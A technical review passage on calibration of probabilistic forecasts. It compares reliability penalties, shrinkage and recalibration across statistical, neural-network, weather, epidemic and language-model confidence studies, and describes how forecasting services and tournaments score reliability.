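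Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, define the best shrinkage factor as the one that gives a slope of 1 in the target population, and note that it also minimises the expected squared error of the predictions. They compared two ways to estimate it. The bootstrap method draws many samples with replacement from the original patients, refits the model to each sample, and averages the slopes of the refitted models on the original data. The older method is a simple formula,

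$$1-\frac{Q}{LR},$$

where Q is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept and LR is twice the improvement in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors. With 10 coefficients and an LR of 50, the factor is 0.8.

Across 14,156 simulated scenarios, the median size of the bias was 0.007 for the bootstrap and 0.032 for the formula. The formula shrank too little when the predictors separated patients well and too much when they separated them poorly. The bootstrap was nearly right on average in most scenarios, but its estimates varied so much in small samples that Pate and colleagues say it gives no guarantee for any single dataset. They also cite earlier simulations showing that estimates of the shrinkage factor tend to be negatively correlated with the best factor, so the datasets that need the most shrinkage tend to get too little.

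Penalised regression can also shrink predictions too much. In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) attribute some of this to how the penalty is usually chosen. Tenfold cross-validation fits each trial model to only 90 per cent of the patients, and because smaller samples need heavier penalties, the chosen penalty tends to be too heavy for the full dataset. They instead sample patients with replacement to create a dataset large enough that 90 per cent of it matches the original in size. This improved calibration slopes in their simulations.

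*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) likewise warns that shrinkage improves the calibration slope on average but makes it more variable, so shrinkage doesn't necessarily make an acceptably calibrated model more likely.

The linear example shows when this variability outweighs the benefit. If the developer estimates the slope from n held-out cases, the error in the estimate adds about 1.33/n to the mean squared error on new outcomes. Perfect shrinkage reduces the mean squared error by 0.17, so shrinking by the estimated slope helps, on average, with more than about eight held-out cases. If the regression has only 5 coefficients for 100 cases, the estimation noise falls to 0.05, the slope is 0.95, and perfect shrinkage reduces the mean squared error by only 0.0024. The developer would then need some 440 held-out cases for the benefit to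 match the added error, and those cases would probably be more useful for training. A held-out reliability term has the same problem because on a small set it pulls the model towards a slope that is partly chance.

Forecasts can also have a correct calibration slope and still be unreliable. The logistic curve fitted to the two overlapping classes has a slope of exactly 1, on both the training data and new cases, because no rescaling of its log-odds would improve the score. Yet its forecasts of 0.7 come true only half the time. A penalty on the slope would not detect this error even with unlimited held-out data, but a reliability diagram would show it on the training data.

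## What experiments with reliability penalties have found

A heavier reliability penalty can't improve the average score on the data used for fitting, but it can on new data if the model would otherwise have fitted noise. Experiments have found both gains and losses in accuracy, depending largely on which model the researchers chose as the baseline.

### Eight benchmark datasets

The most favourable results come from Camporeale and Carè, who tested ACCRUE on eight public datasets. In each of 50 runs they trained one neural network for the central forecast and another for the spread. They trained the spread network on the ACCRUE loss and, for comparison, on the CRPS alone. They measured calibration error as the largest gap between the diagonal and a reliability diagram of the PIT values. The table gives medians on test data.

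| Dataset | Cases | CRPS: trained on CRPS alone | CRPS: ACCRUE | Calibration error: trained on CRPS alone | Calibration error: ACCRUE | Calibration error: ACCRUE, then recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 26.0% | 19.5% | 24.3% |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 26.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| Energy | 768 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 29.3% | 13.0% | 29.2% |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 22.6% | 11.5% | 14.4% |
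| Wine | 1,599 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 16.0% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 15.9% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Protein | 45,730 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 13.1% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

ACCRUE was more reliable than CRPS-only training on all eight datasets. Its CRPS was lower on six and, after rounding, the same on the other two. Rounding also makes the size of most of these gains uncertain. On Kin8nm, for example, CRPS fell from 0.17 to 0.16, which could be a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to 11 per cent.

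If forecast errors are normal and every forecast spread is half the correct size, the largest calibration gap is 16 per cent, about what the CRPS-trained network had on Kin8nm. ACCRUE's 5.8 per cent would correspond to spreads about a fifth too small. Widening the spreads from half to four-fifths of the correct size would lower the expected CRPS by about 6 per cent, which is consistent with the published fall. On the Energy data, 29 per cent would correspond to spreads a quarter of the correct size.

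The CRPS-trained network is a weak baseline because it is so unreliable. If overconfidence is the cause, a developer could correct much of it by multiplying every spread by one factor chosen on held-out data. Camporeale and Carè tested recalibration, using the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, on ACCRUE's spreads but not on those of the CRPS-trained network. It made ACCRUE's forecasts less reliable on six of the eight datasets. They mention no separate data for fitting the recalibration map and say that all methods used the same training sets. If the map was fitted to training errors that were smaller than the errors on new cases, it could easily have made the forecasts less reliable.

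Recalibration improved reliability slightly on the Protein and Wine datasets but worsened the CRPS, from 0.37 to 0.47 on Protein and from 0.48 to 0.50 on Wine. Camporeale and Carè take this as evidence that recalibration tends to reduce accuracy. The Protein result is odd because the CRPS rose by about a quarter while the calibration error barely changed. It is weak evidence about how a recalibration map fitted properly on held-out cases would perform.

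They also tried a much cruder method, which sorts the cases into at most ten clusters and gives every case in a cluster the same spread. On the Wine dataset, it beat ACCRUE on both measures, with a CRPS of 0.46 and a calibration error of 8.0 per cent, although they had picked the best number of clusters afterwards. It was less reliable than ACCRUE on the other seven datasets.

Sampling noise accounts for part of the remaining error on the small datasets. The Yacht dataset has at most 92 test cases, and with so few, even a perfect forecaster would typically show a gap of 8 or 9 per cent. For Protein that gap would be below 1 per cent, so ACCRUE's 5.4 per cent there reflects real unreliability.

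### Temperatures at Denver airport

Bandy and colleagues tested their skewed versions of ACCRUE on one-hour-ahead temperature forecasts for Denver. The central forecasts came from an American weather model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh. They trained a network on data from 2022 to predict the uncertainty from the previous hour's dew point, wind speed and pressure, then tested it on 4,321 hours in the first half of 2023.

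The single-valued forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.154 degrees. Adding uncertainty with ACCRUE gave a CRPS of 0.832 with the two-piece normal distribution and 0.831 with the asymmetric Laplace. Two existing methods did about as well. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build forecasts with guaranteed average coverage, scored 0.833, and EasyUQ, which learns a distribution from past pairs of forecast and outcome, scored 0.831. EasyUQ had the best of the four scores when compared to four decimals, but the best and worst differed by only 0.3 per cent. Both existing methods used only the weather model's temperature forecast, so ACCRUE's three extra inputs brought no visible benefit.

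Bandy and colleagues also write that ACCRUE had the lowest loss under its own objective. That loss combines the CRPS with the reliability score, so it isn't comparable with the other methods' CRPS, and they give no reliability score for those methods. They warn that training on the CRPS alone could lead to overfitting, but they didn't include a network trained that way, so the Denver results can't show whether the reliability term had any effect.

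In a synthetic test, the errors came from a gamma distribution, which belongs to neither of the two distribution families used. The 50 per cent intervals matched the true ones closely, but the 95 per cent intervals tended to be too narrow.

### Wind speeds at 124 British stations

Wessel and colleagues did include a baseline trained on the CRPS alone. They corrected the British Met Office's ensemble forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to March 2022.

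They compared three types of model. The simplest is a truncated normal distribution whose centre and spread depend on the ensemble through a few coefficients. The distributional network uses the same distribution but computes the centre and spread with a neural network. The generative network uses no fixed formula for the distribution and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast.

They added the general miscalibration penalty, the tail penalty or the threshold-weighted CRPS to each model's CRPS. The last two concern strong winds and used a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5 per cent of observations exceeded. The table shows the percentage improvement over the baseline on test data when the added term had a weight of 5. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse.

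| Model | Added term | CRPS | Reliability overall | Reliability in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | General penalty | −0.28 | 17 | −10 |
| Simple | Tail penalty | −4.77 | −187 | 65 |
| Simple | Weighted CRPS | −0.09 | −14 | 45 |
| Distributional network | General penalty | −0.12 | 41 | −59 |
| Distributional network | Tail penalty | −0.12 | −16 | 2 |
| Distributional network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11 | 10 | 49 |
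| Generative network | General penalty | −0.02 | 15 | 33 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98 | −42 | 57 |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.15 | 1 | 49 |

The CRPS got worse in all nine cases. Under the general penalty it worsened by at most 0.28 per cent, while overall reliability improved by 15 to 41 per cent. The simple model was already fairly reliable overall, so even small changes in its overall reliability are large in percentage terms. Wessel and colleagues note that under the tail penalty, its overall reliability worsened by 187 per cent, but this was a smaller absolute change than the 65 per cent improvement in tail reliability.

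The general penalty made strong-wind forecasts less reliable for two of the three models. It made them more reliable for the third, a generative network, probably by widening the network's distributions so that fewer outcomes fell outside the range of its 250 simulated values.

The weighted CRPS did surprisingly well, improving reliability in the tail by 45 to 49 per cent for every model while worsening the CRPS by no more than 0.15 per cent. The tail penalty improved tail reliability by between 2 and 65 per cent and worsened the CRPS by up to 4.8 per cent. A weight of 5 doesn't mean the same thing for both terms, so these results don't compare them at equal strength. The weighted CRPS does have the advantage of keeping the objective proper.

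Increasing the weight of the general penalty didn't help the simple model. At larger weights the penalty began to fit noise, so the model's overall reliability kept improving on the training data but not on the test data, and the fitted coefficients became somewhat unstable.

Wessel and colleagues trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starting points. The CRPS and overall reliability hardly varied. The distributional network's reliability in the tail ranged from reasonable to severely wrong, although the data and objective were the same each time. Adding the tail penalty or the weighted CRPS made the networks much more alike. The ones with the worst tails improved most, and some that were already good got slightly worse. Part of that pattern is regression to the mean, since a network that was bad by luck will usually look better after any further training.

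A batch of 2,048 forecasts contains only about 50 winds above the threshold, too few for a stable penalty, so Wessel and colleagues first trained the networks on the CRPS and then ran 50 extra steps on the whole training set with the penalty added. They report no control networks given 50 extra steps on the CRPS alone, which would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of more training. They also didn't test recalibration.

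### Penalties against recalibration on 57 datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, made the broadest comparison of penalties with recalibration, using 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 cases. Two of their networks forecast a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained on the logarithmic score and the other on the CRPS, and a third network forecast 64 quantiles. They measured unreliability by the average gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and the diagonal.

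Recalibration made the forecasts significantly more reliable than the penalties did for every network. It also gave the better CRPS for the quantile network, but the penalised versions of the two mixture networks usually had a better CRPS than the recalibrated ones. For the mixture network trained on the logarithmic score, every penalty improved reliability without significantly harming the CRPS, the logarithmic score or sharpness.

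They attribute recalibration's advantage to a guarantee that penalties lack. Suppose the developer sets aside 99 cases and computes their PIT values. If a new case comes from the same source, its PIT value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has exactly a 90 per cent chance of landing at or below the 90th place, however bad the original model was. A penalty computed on training data doesn't provide this guarantee, because the network has already been fitted to those cases. However, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and with one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage at that level would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

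The two approaches were compared on unequal terms. Recalibration could use an extra 15 per cent of each dataset, which was withheld from the penalised networks. For the penalties, Dheur and Ben Taieb tried six weights, including zero, and kept the one with the best reliability among those that raised the validation CRPS by no more than 10 per cent. They suggest that this cap explains the penalties' better CRPS. The cap is loose, since for normal forecasts even halving every standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by only 8 per cent.

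The reported differences are standardised effects, meaning the difference between two methods divided by the variation between runs. If the runs were very similar, an effect can therefore be "huge" even when the CRPS has barely changed. The results show which method did better more often, but not how much a user would gain.

Applying a penalty first and recalibrating afterwards was not significantly more reliable than recalibrating alone, and the CRPS and logarithmic score got worse. If recalibration removes most of the unreliability either way, the worse scores suggest that the penalty damaged a part of the forecast that recalibration can't repair.

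### Recalibration inside the training loop

A year later the same researchers reversed the sign of the penalty. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, recalibrate the network's forecasts at every training step and score the recalibrated version. If f is the density that the network forecasts and h is the density of the PIT values in the current batch, the recalibrated density is f(y) times h(F(y)), and its logarithmic score is

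$$-\log f(y)-\log h(F(y)).$$

The last term, averaged over the batch, is the entropy of the PIT values, which is zero if their histogram is flat and negative otherwise. An earlier penalty, quantile regularisation, subtracts this entropy from the objective to push the histogram towards flatness. The new method adds it, so the network is not penalised for an uneven histogram that recalibration can flatten.

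If the network halves every predicted spread and the errors are normal, its logarithmic score gets worse by 0.81, but the entropy term is −0.81, so the total doesn't change. Under quantile regularisation with weight λ, the total would instead rise by 0.81(1 + λ). The new objective lets the network make improvements that recalibration can't supply. Berta and colleagues similarly choose the stopping epoch by refinement error.

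After training, Dheur and Ben Taieb recalibrated once more on held-out cases, because the network had already seen the training batches. On most of the same 57 datasets, their method had a better logarithmic score than ordinary training, with or without recalibration at the end. The ordinarily trained network that was not recalibrated had the advantage of also training on the held-out cases. Weights other than 1 on the entropy term made the score worse. Each batch took nearly twice as long to train on as in ordinary training.

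This result supports addressing reliability during training, but it does not support reliability penalties, because the method improves the score by no longer penalising the raw network for errors that it can correct later.

### Weather ensembles

In *DIAL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) start with FourCastNet 3, an AI weather model that produces an ensemble by adding random noise at every six-hour step. They leave the model unchanged and train a controller to adjust the noise during the forecast. The training optimises a version of the CRPS that covers several spatial scales, subject to a limit on unreliability.

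They measure unreliability separately for each variable, scale and lead time. FourCastNet 3 is overconfident at large scales and underconfident at the smallest, so the two errors would cancel in a single global average. They compare the ensemble's averages, squares and correlations with those of the observed weather, and pool the differences over many forecasts before squaring them.

On 60 forecasts from 2022, each with 30 members, the controller lowered the multiscale CRPS from 1 (the unmodified model) to 0.917. The typical mismatch between the ensemble's spread and its error fell from about 24 per cent to 9. Wang and colleagues then removed the reliability limit to see what it contributed:

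| | Multiscale CRPS | Improvement in the ensemble mean's error | Unreliability as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reliability limit | 0.9173 | 2.1% | 0.59 |
| Without it | 0.9133 | 2.3% | 1.14 |

The limit halved unreliability and worsened the CRPS by 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. The interval for the controller's 1.6 per cent lead over its closest rival ran from 0.05 to 3.1 per cent, so a difference of 0.4 per cent could be chance. The best method that corrected finished forecasts scored 0.937, which is worse than the controller with or without the limit, so the reliability term does not explain why that method did worse.

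Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, found a case in which a reliability penalty might be useful, but didn't test one. Roberts corrected forecasts of weekly temperature with a network that lets the ensemble members exchange information. Training minimised the adjusted CRPS, which compensates for a small ensemble by assuming that its members are independent draws from one distribution.

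With nine members, the network scored slightly better than an alternative that processed each member separately, but its spread was about 20 per cent too large. With three members, the spread was 2.8 times too large. When Roberts applied the nine-member network to 100-member forecasts, the apparent improvement in week-to-week anomalies disappeared, and the corrected forecasts were somewhat worse than the uncorrected ones.

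Training had exploited a flaw in the adjusted CRPS, which subtracts half the average distance between members as a measure of spread. Members that exchange information can be farther apart on average than independent draws from the same distribution. Roberts shows this with a simple linear correction of a perfectly reliable three-member ensemble. The correction with the best adjusted CRPS multiplies each member's deviation from the ensemble mean by 2.4, which improves the score from 0.56 to 0.45.

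Choosing the correction by reliability conditions instead leaves the reliable ensemble unchanged. Roberts mentions reliability constraints in the loss as a possible remedy for the network too, but the paper processes each member separately, which makes the score valid again. The spread then stayed close to the error whether training used three members or nine. A reliability check would have revealed the problem in either case, while the score alone made the faulty network look better.

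### Language models that state a confidence

Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text by minimising the logarithmic score, but the reinforcement learning that often follows doesn't score probabilities. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model is.

Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), asked the model to state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

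$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr].$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right, and it is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right, so the two aims don't conflict. They can conflict under the logarithmic score. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31 if it gave its best answer and stated a confidence of 30 per cent, but it could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

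In one experiment, adding the Brier score to the reward made the stated confidences much better calibrated than ordinary reinforcement learning did, without reducing the share of correct answers. It also worked better than training a separate classifier afterwards to judge the answers. But the Brier score is a proper score, not a reliability penalty. The experiment compared reinforcement learning with and without a proper score in the reward, so it supports using a single proper score at least as well as it supports using a weighted sum.

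### Data, flexibility and the missing comparison

Differences in how much noise each model could fit can explain most of the disagreement between these studies. For Boston Housing, Camporeale and Carè's spread network had about 1,200 weights and only 354 training cases. It also learned from another network's training errors, which tend to be smaller than errors on new data. Both would make the forecasts overconfident, in which case a term that restrains the spreads can improve both reliability and the CRPS.

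Wessel and colleagues had nearly 80,000 pairs of forecast and observation if no readings were missing, and their simple model had eight coefficients for each of four groups of stations. A model this simple is unlikely to fit noise with that much data, but it can easily have the wrong shape. The penalty then has to reduce accuracy to improve reliability, and it did so here. The loss of accuracy was small because the CRPS changes very little when the coefficients move slightly away from their best values.

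The Protein data don't fit the idea that small samples cause the miscalibration, because training on CRPS alone still left a calibration error of 13 per cent with some 32,000 training cases. A likelier cause is that a normal distribution centred on the forecast describes the errors poorly. The reported improvement in CRPS, from 0.38 to 0.37, could be mostly rounding.

Nobody has run the comparison that would settle how useful the penalties are. It would test four versions of the same network and give each the same total amount of data. The first would train on a proper score alone, the second would add a reliability penalty, the third would instead add an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, and the fourth would train on the proper score and then be recalibrated on held-out cases. The developer would choose every setting by the same proper score, repeat the test with small and large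 samples, and report results for the tails separately. Dheur and Ben Taieb's 2023 study came closest, but it had no ordinary regulariser and gave recalibration extra data.

If reliability penalties work by preventing overfitting, their advantage over training on the proper score alone should shrink as the sample grows. They would beat recalibration too only if they lowered the refinement error. The only direct test of this is by Dheur and Ben Taieb, who recalibrated penalised networks and found that the penalties made the scores worse.

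## How forecasting services, hubs and tournaments handle the trade-off

Forecasting services have to choose models and corrections before that comparison is available. Most rank forecasts on a proper score and check reliability separately. They differ mainly in what they do when a forecast scores well but fails a reliability check.

### The European Centre's headline scores

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tracks its progress with headline scores. Its Technical Advisory Committee endorsed two primary and four supplementary ones in October 2010. The headline score for the ensemble is the number of days ahead at which the CRPS skill score for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, measured against a climatological forecast, falls to 25 per cent. Haiden (2024), in *ECMWF forecast performance*, plots this score back to 2001.

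ECMWF publishes two headline scores for its ensemble rainfall forecasts. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, explain that the CRPS skill score is more sensitive to reliability, while the diagonal skill score gives more weight to telling occasions apart. In the latest results only the diagonal score had improved, a difference that a single combined score would not have shown.

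*ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, by Haiden, Richardson and colleagues, describes a later addition, the share of five-day temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 degrees. This share fell from about 7 to 3 per cent in 20 years. It is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper score, because counting only large penalties changes which forecast is best to give. The same thing happens if a judge counts forecasts with a Brier score above 0.3. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.6. Saying 0.6 gives a score of 0.36 if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects to be counted 40 per cent of the time. Saying 0.5 gives 0.25 either way and is never counted. The share of large errors is harmless as a summary, but developers shouldn't tune a model to it.

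The Centre's main reliability check compares the ensemble's average spread with the average error of its mean. Haiden and colleagues call a match between the two necessary but not sufficient for reliability, since the spread should also be larger on days when the error tends to be larger. They therefore sort forecasts by spread into groups of equal size and plot the average error of each group. For most global models, the line departs clearly from the diagonal, where spread equals error, one day ahead but is much closer to it six days ahead.

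### When the score and the check disagree

In November 2024 ECMWF introduced an upgrade, Cycle 49r1, that improved the CRPS of one-day-ahead winter wind forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 12 per cent. A larger ensemble spread near the ground was one of the main causes. Forecasters later noticed that some ensemble members gave rather extreme scenarios. ECMWF kept the upgrade and planned to reduce the spread in a later one. Its next upgrade, introduced on 12 May 2026, included a revision for that purpose.

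The Centre's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is a clearer case. Its developers trained it on a version of the CRPS, and it became operational in July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the Centre's AI models typically reduce medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent compared with its physics-based forecasts. But ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* records that the ensemble's spread is too large on average for a range of variables. The AI ensemble starts from disturbances the same size as those used in the physics-based ensemble, and the Centre was investigating whether to rescale them.

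If the Centre had put reliability first, this failure could have kept the AI ensemble out of service. Instead, the Centre ran the ensemble and listed the failure as a fault to repair. That is sensible if the spread is only moderately wrong, because the error then worsens CRPS by much less than the AI ensemble improves it. Users who depend on the width of the distribution still need to know about the fault, and ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* advises them to consult reliability diagrams and interpret the forecasts accordingly.

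### Relabelling before blending at the Met Office

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, uses a reliability diagram to correct its forecasts. *Improving the blend of multiple weather forecast sources by Reliability Calibration* (Evans, Rust and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service joins a detailed British ensemble, which covers the next five days, to a coarser global one that extends to eight. The two represent showers differently, so the forecast can change abruptly where one replaces the other.

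Before blending forecasts, the Met Office builds a reliability diagram for each threshold, such as rain heavier than 0.03 millimetres an hour. It pools data from all the grid points over the past 30 days, but builds separate diagrams for each combination of start time and lead time. It then uses these diagrams to adjust the probabilities in today's forecast.

Noise in the diagram can cause a higher raw probability to receive a lower new label. Rain forecasts sometimes showed unrealistically low probabilities for this reason. The Met Office now merges bins that hold very few cases or whose labels don't rise with the raw probability, then forces the remaining labels to rise.

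It scores the results with the ranked probability skill score, which adds up Brier scores over a few thresholds and compares the total with that of a reference forecast. For cloud cover, the correction removed much of the global ensemble's large reliability penalty in February and March but less in June and July. The raw forecasts overstated cloud in May and began to understate it in June, so a correction trained on a 30-day window was probably still adjusting for the previous month's error.

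Evans and colleagues wanted to improve reliability without reducing resolution, and they list reduced sharpness as a caveat. A correction for overconfidence should reduce sharpness somewhat, but merging bins can also reduce resolution.

Calibrating two sources first doesn't guarantee that their average is reliable. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two reliable sources each forecast a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, with errors that are independent once the outcome is known. When both forecasts are 0.8, the event happens 94 per cent of the time, but the average is still 0.8. The effect should be smaller for weather models because they make similar errors, but their average still needs its own reliability check.

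### Correcting each ensemble member in Belgium

Belgium's Royal Meteorological Institute corrects the European Centre's forecasts at 11 weather stations with the member-by-member method of Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem. In the operational version, the institute chooses the coefficients by minimising the CRPS while matching the ensemble's average spread to its error (Demaeyer, Vannitsem and Van Schaeybroeck, 2021, *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts at the Belgian met service*).

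The institute refits the coefficients twice a week on re-forecasts, which are runs of the current model for past dates. A five-week window with two dates a week and 20 past years gives about 200 cases for each station and lead time.

In the summer of 2020 the correction improved the CRPS mainly by making the forecasts more reliable, and resolution hardly changed. Subtracting the average bias did as well as the full method for ordinary temperature, but correcting the variability too helped further for wind gusts and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures. Resolution fell slightly for the daily maximum and minimum, and Demaeyer and colleagues suggest that further predictors might recover some of the loss.

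The full correction usually left a larger average bias than the simple one, because it is fitted to minimise the CRPS even when that leaves some bias. Splitting the CRPS into reliability and resolution shows where the improvement came from.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

Epidemic hubs collect forecasts from many research teams and usually combine them into an ensemble. The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles of the number of deaths, which give a median and 11 central intervals. It ranked models on the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the proper interval score that critics recommended in the wind-power dispute. With median m and K intervals, each with a probability $\alpha_k$ of missing the outcome, the score is

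$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left[\frac{|y-m|}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{width}_k+\text{distance outside}_k\right)\right].$$

For example, a team forecasts a median of 100 deaths, a 50 per cent interval of 80 to 120 and a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 170. If 110 people die, the score is 7.2. If 180 die, it is 49.2, mostly because the outcome lies outside both intervals. With many intervals the score approximates the CRPS.

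The hub reported the coverage of the 50 and 95 per cent intervals alongside the score. Coverage shows whether a poor score comes from intervals that are too narrow, but a team can't win by having the right coverage. Measured coverage is also less certain than you would expect from the number of forecasts. A thousand forecasts may come from 50 states over 20 weeks, and one unexpected wave can push many outcomes outside their intervals at once.

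### Shortlists in hydrology

Some hydrologists keep reliability and sharpness as separate criteria and look for Pareto optimal methods, meaning those for which no other method does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. McInerney and colleagues (2017) compared eight ways of modelling errors in daily river flow on 23 catchments in Australia and the United States. They measured reliability, sharpness (which they call precision) and bias in the total volume of water. No method was best on all three. Three simple transformations of the flow were Pareto optimal in rivers that always run, and two of the three were in rivers that sometimes dry up.

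The result depends on whether the second measure is sharpness or resolution. The four forecasters from earlier sections show this, with the average variance of their forecasts as the measure of sharpness:

| Forecaster | Reliability term | Average forecast variance | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

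On reliability and sharpness, only C drops out, because B is equally reliable and sharper. A stays because its overconfidence makes its forecasts sharper than D's. On reliability and resolution, A drops out as well, since D sorts the occasions equally well and is more reliable. That leaves a choice between B and D, and D would have the better Brier score.

A shortlist lets users with different needs choose differently, but it doesn't specify how much reliability a given gain in sharpness is worth. Hydrologists also use proper scores. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* (2025) calls the CRPS vital as the field moves towards probabilistic forecasts, though still unintuitive for many users.

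### Tournaments and AI benchmarks

Tournaments need a single ranking. In the AI Weather Quest, a contest for AI forecasts several weeks ahead, ECMWF (2026) scores 42 teams every week with the ranked probability skill score and adds up the scores over 13 weeks. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ranks tournament entrants by how far their logarithmic scores beat those of the other entrants, and publishes calibration curves separately. ForecastBench, which compares language models with human forecasters, based its ranking on the Brier score. All three rank entrants by a proper score, so unreliability affects the ranking only through that score.

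A prize for first place can still reward exaggeration. Suppose two entrants both believe that an event has a probability of 0.7, but one reports 0.7 and the other reports 0.8. Exaggerating worsens the second entrant's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but gives them a 70 per cent chance of beating the first. This incentive weakens in contests with many questions, because the small expected losses add up faster than the effects of luck. A calibration curve can also help to reveal a winner who exaggerated.

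### Bins and short records

All these reliability checks are estimates, and some of their errors don't average out. Chance gaps between forecast and frequency count as unreliability, and in a bin of n cases with a true frequency f they add f(1 − f)/n on average. A perfectly reliable forecaster with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten values from 0.05 to 0.95 would have an expected reliability term of 0.017, which is worse than A's true value of 0.01. Using twenty bins would roughly double the term, while 1,000 forecasts over the original ten values would reduce it to 0.0017.

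Wide bins cause the opposite error by hiding miscalibration. If an event happens half the time whether the forecast is 0.4 or 0.6, a bin with equal numbers of each has an average forecast of 0.5, so the forecasts appear perfectly reliable.

The isotonic diagrams that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan published in 2021 do not require the analyst to choose bins, and they show how much deviation to expect by chance. The analyst simulates many sets of outcomes as if every stated probability were right, fits a rising step curve to each set, and shades the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of these curves. If the curve fitted to the real outcomes stays inside this consistency band, the record provides little evidence of unreliability.

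The band is necessary because isotonic regression also fits noise, as the earlier example with eight forecasts showed. Where the true frequency falls as the forecast rises, the curve can only show a flat stretch.

### Small ensembles flatten the reliability curve

A longer record doesn't remove an error that comes from having few ensemble members. The usual forecast probability is the share of members in which the event happens, so it contains sampling noise even if the model is perfect. High forecasts are more often those in which chance added members, and low ones those in which it removed them. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the resulting slope of a line through the reliability diagram. If π is the true probability on each occasion and m the number of members, a perfect model has a slope of

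$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(\pi)}{\operatorname{var}(\pi)+\overline{\pi(1-\pi)}/m},$$

where the bar denotes the average over occasions.

Suppose the true probability π is 0.2 on half of all occasions and 0.4 on the other half. The variance of π is then 0.01, and the average of π(1 − π) is 0.20. With ten members, the noise has a variance of 0.02, so the slope is 0.01/0.03, or one third. In the long run, the event would happen on 39 per cent of occasions when six of the ten members predict it, and on 21 per cent when none do.

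| Members | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.220 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.202 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.200 |

Always forecasting the base rate of 0.3 would score 0.210, so the ten-member forecasts are worse than climatology even though the model is perfect. Moving each forecast two thirds of the way towards 0.3 would lower their score to 0.207. On the five-point scale for seasonal forecasts, a well-measured slope of one third would get at most a 3.

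Analysts can use the ensemble alone to estimate the slope expected of a perfect model, because the average of p(1 − p)/(m − 1) estimates the noise, where p is the share of the m members that forecast the event. Spaeth and Roberts did this for ECMWF's ten-member re-forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead. For temperatures in the top third of the climate's range, the slope was 0.592, against 0.586 for a perfect model. For the middle third, both were 0.128. The middle third looks worse because its true probability varies less from case to case, so noise makes up more of the variation in the forecasts.

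Ten-member forecasts for the middle third mostly ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 27 to 34 per cent. With 100 members, the forecast range narrowed to 19–41 per cent and the range of observed frequencies widened to 23–36 per cent. This comparison used only 20 start dates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Spaeth and Roberts avoid calling the small-ensemble forecasts unreliable because they apply that word to the forecasting system, but a user who takes "60 per cent" at face value is still misled. The expected slope is the right benchmark for a developer, while a user needs either more members or relabelled probabilities. The same distinction applies to scores. The fair CRPS skill score in ECMWF's *Verification methodology* corrects for the number of members, which suits comparisons between models, whereas the ordinary score measures the quality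 of the forecasts people receive.

The flattening can also hide a real fault. Suppose the event happens on 16 per cent of occasions when the model's own probability is 0.2, and on 44 per cent when it is 0.4. The model's probabilities then vary too little between occasions, but with 50 members the flattening cancels this error and the slope is exactly 1. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) uses 100-member forecasts to separate signals that are really too weak from those that only appear too weak because of sampling.

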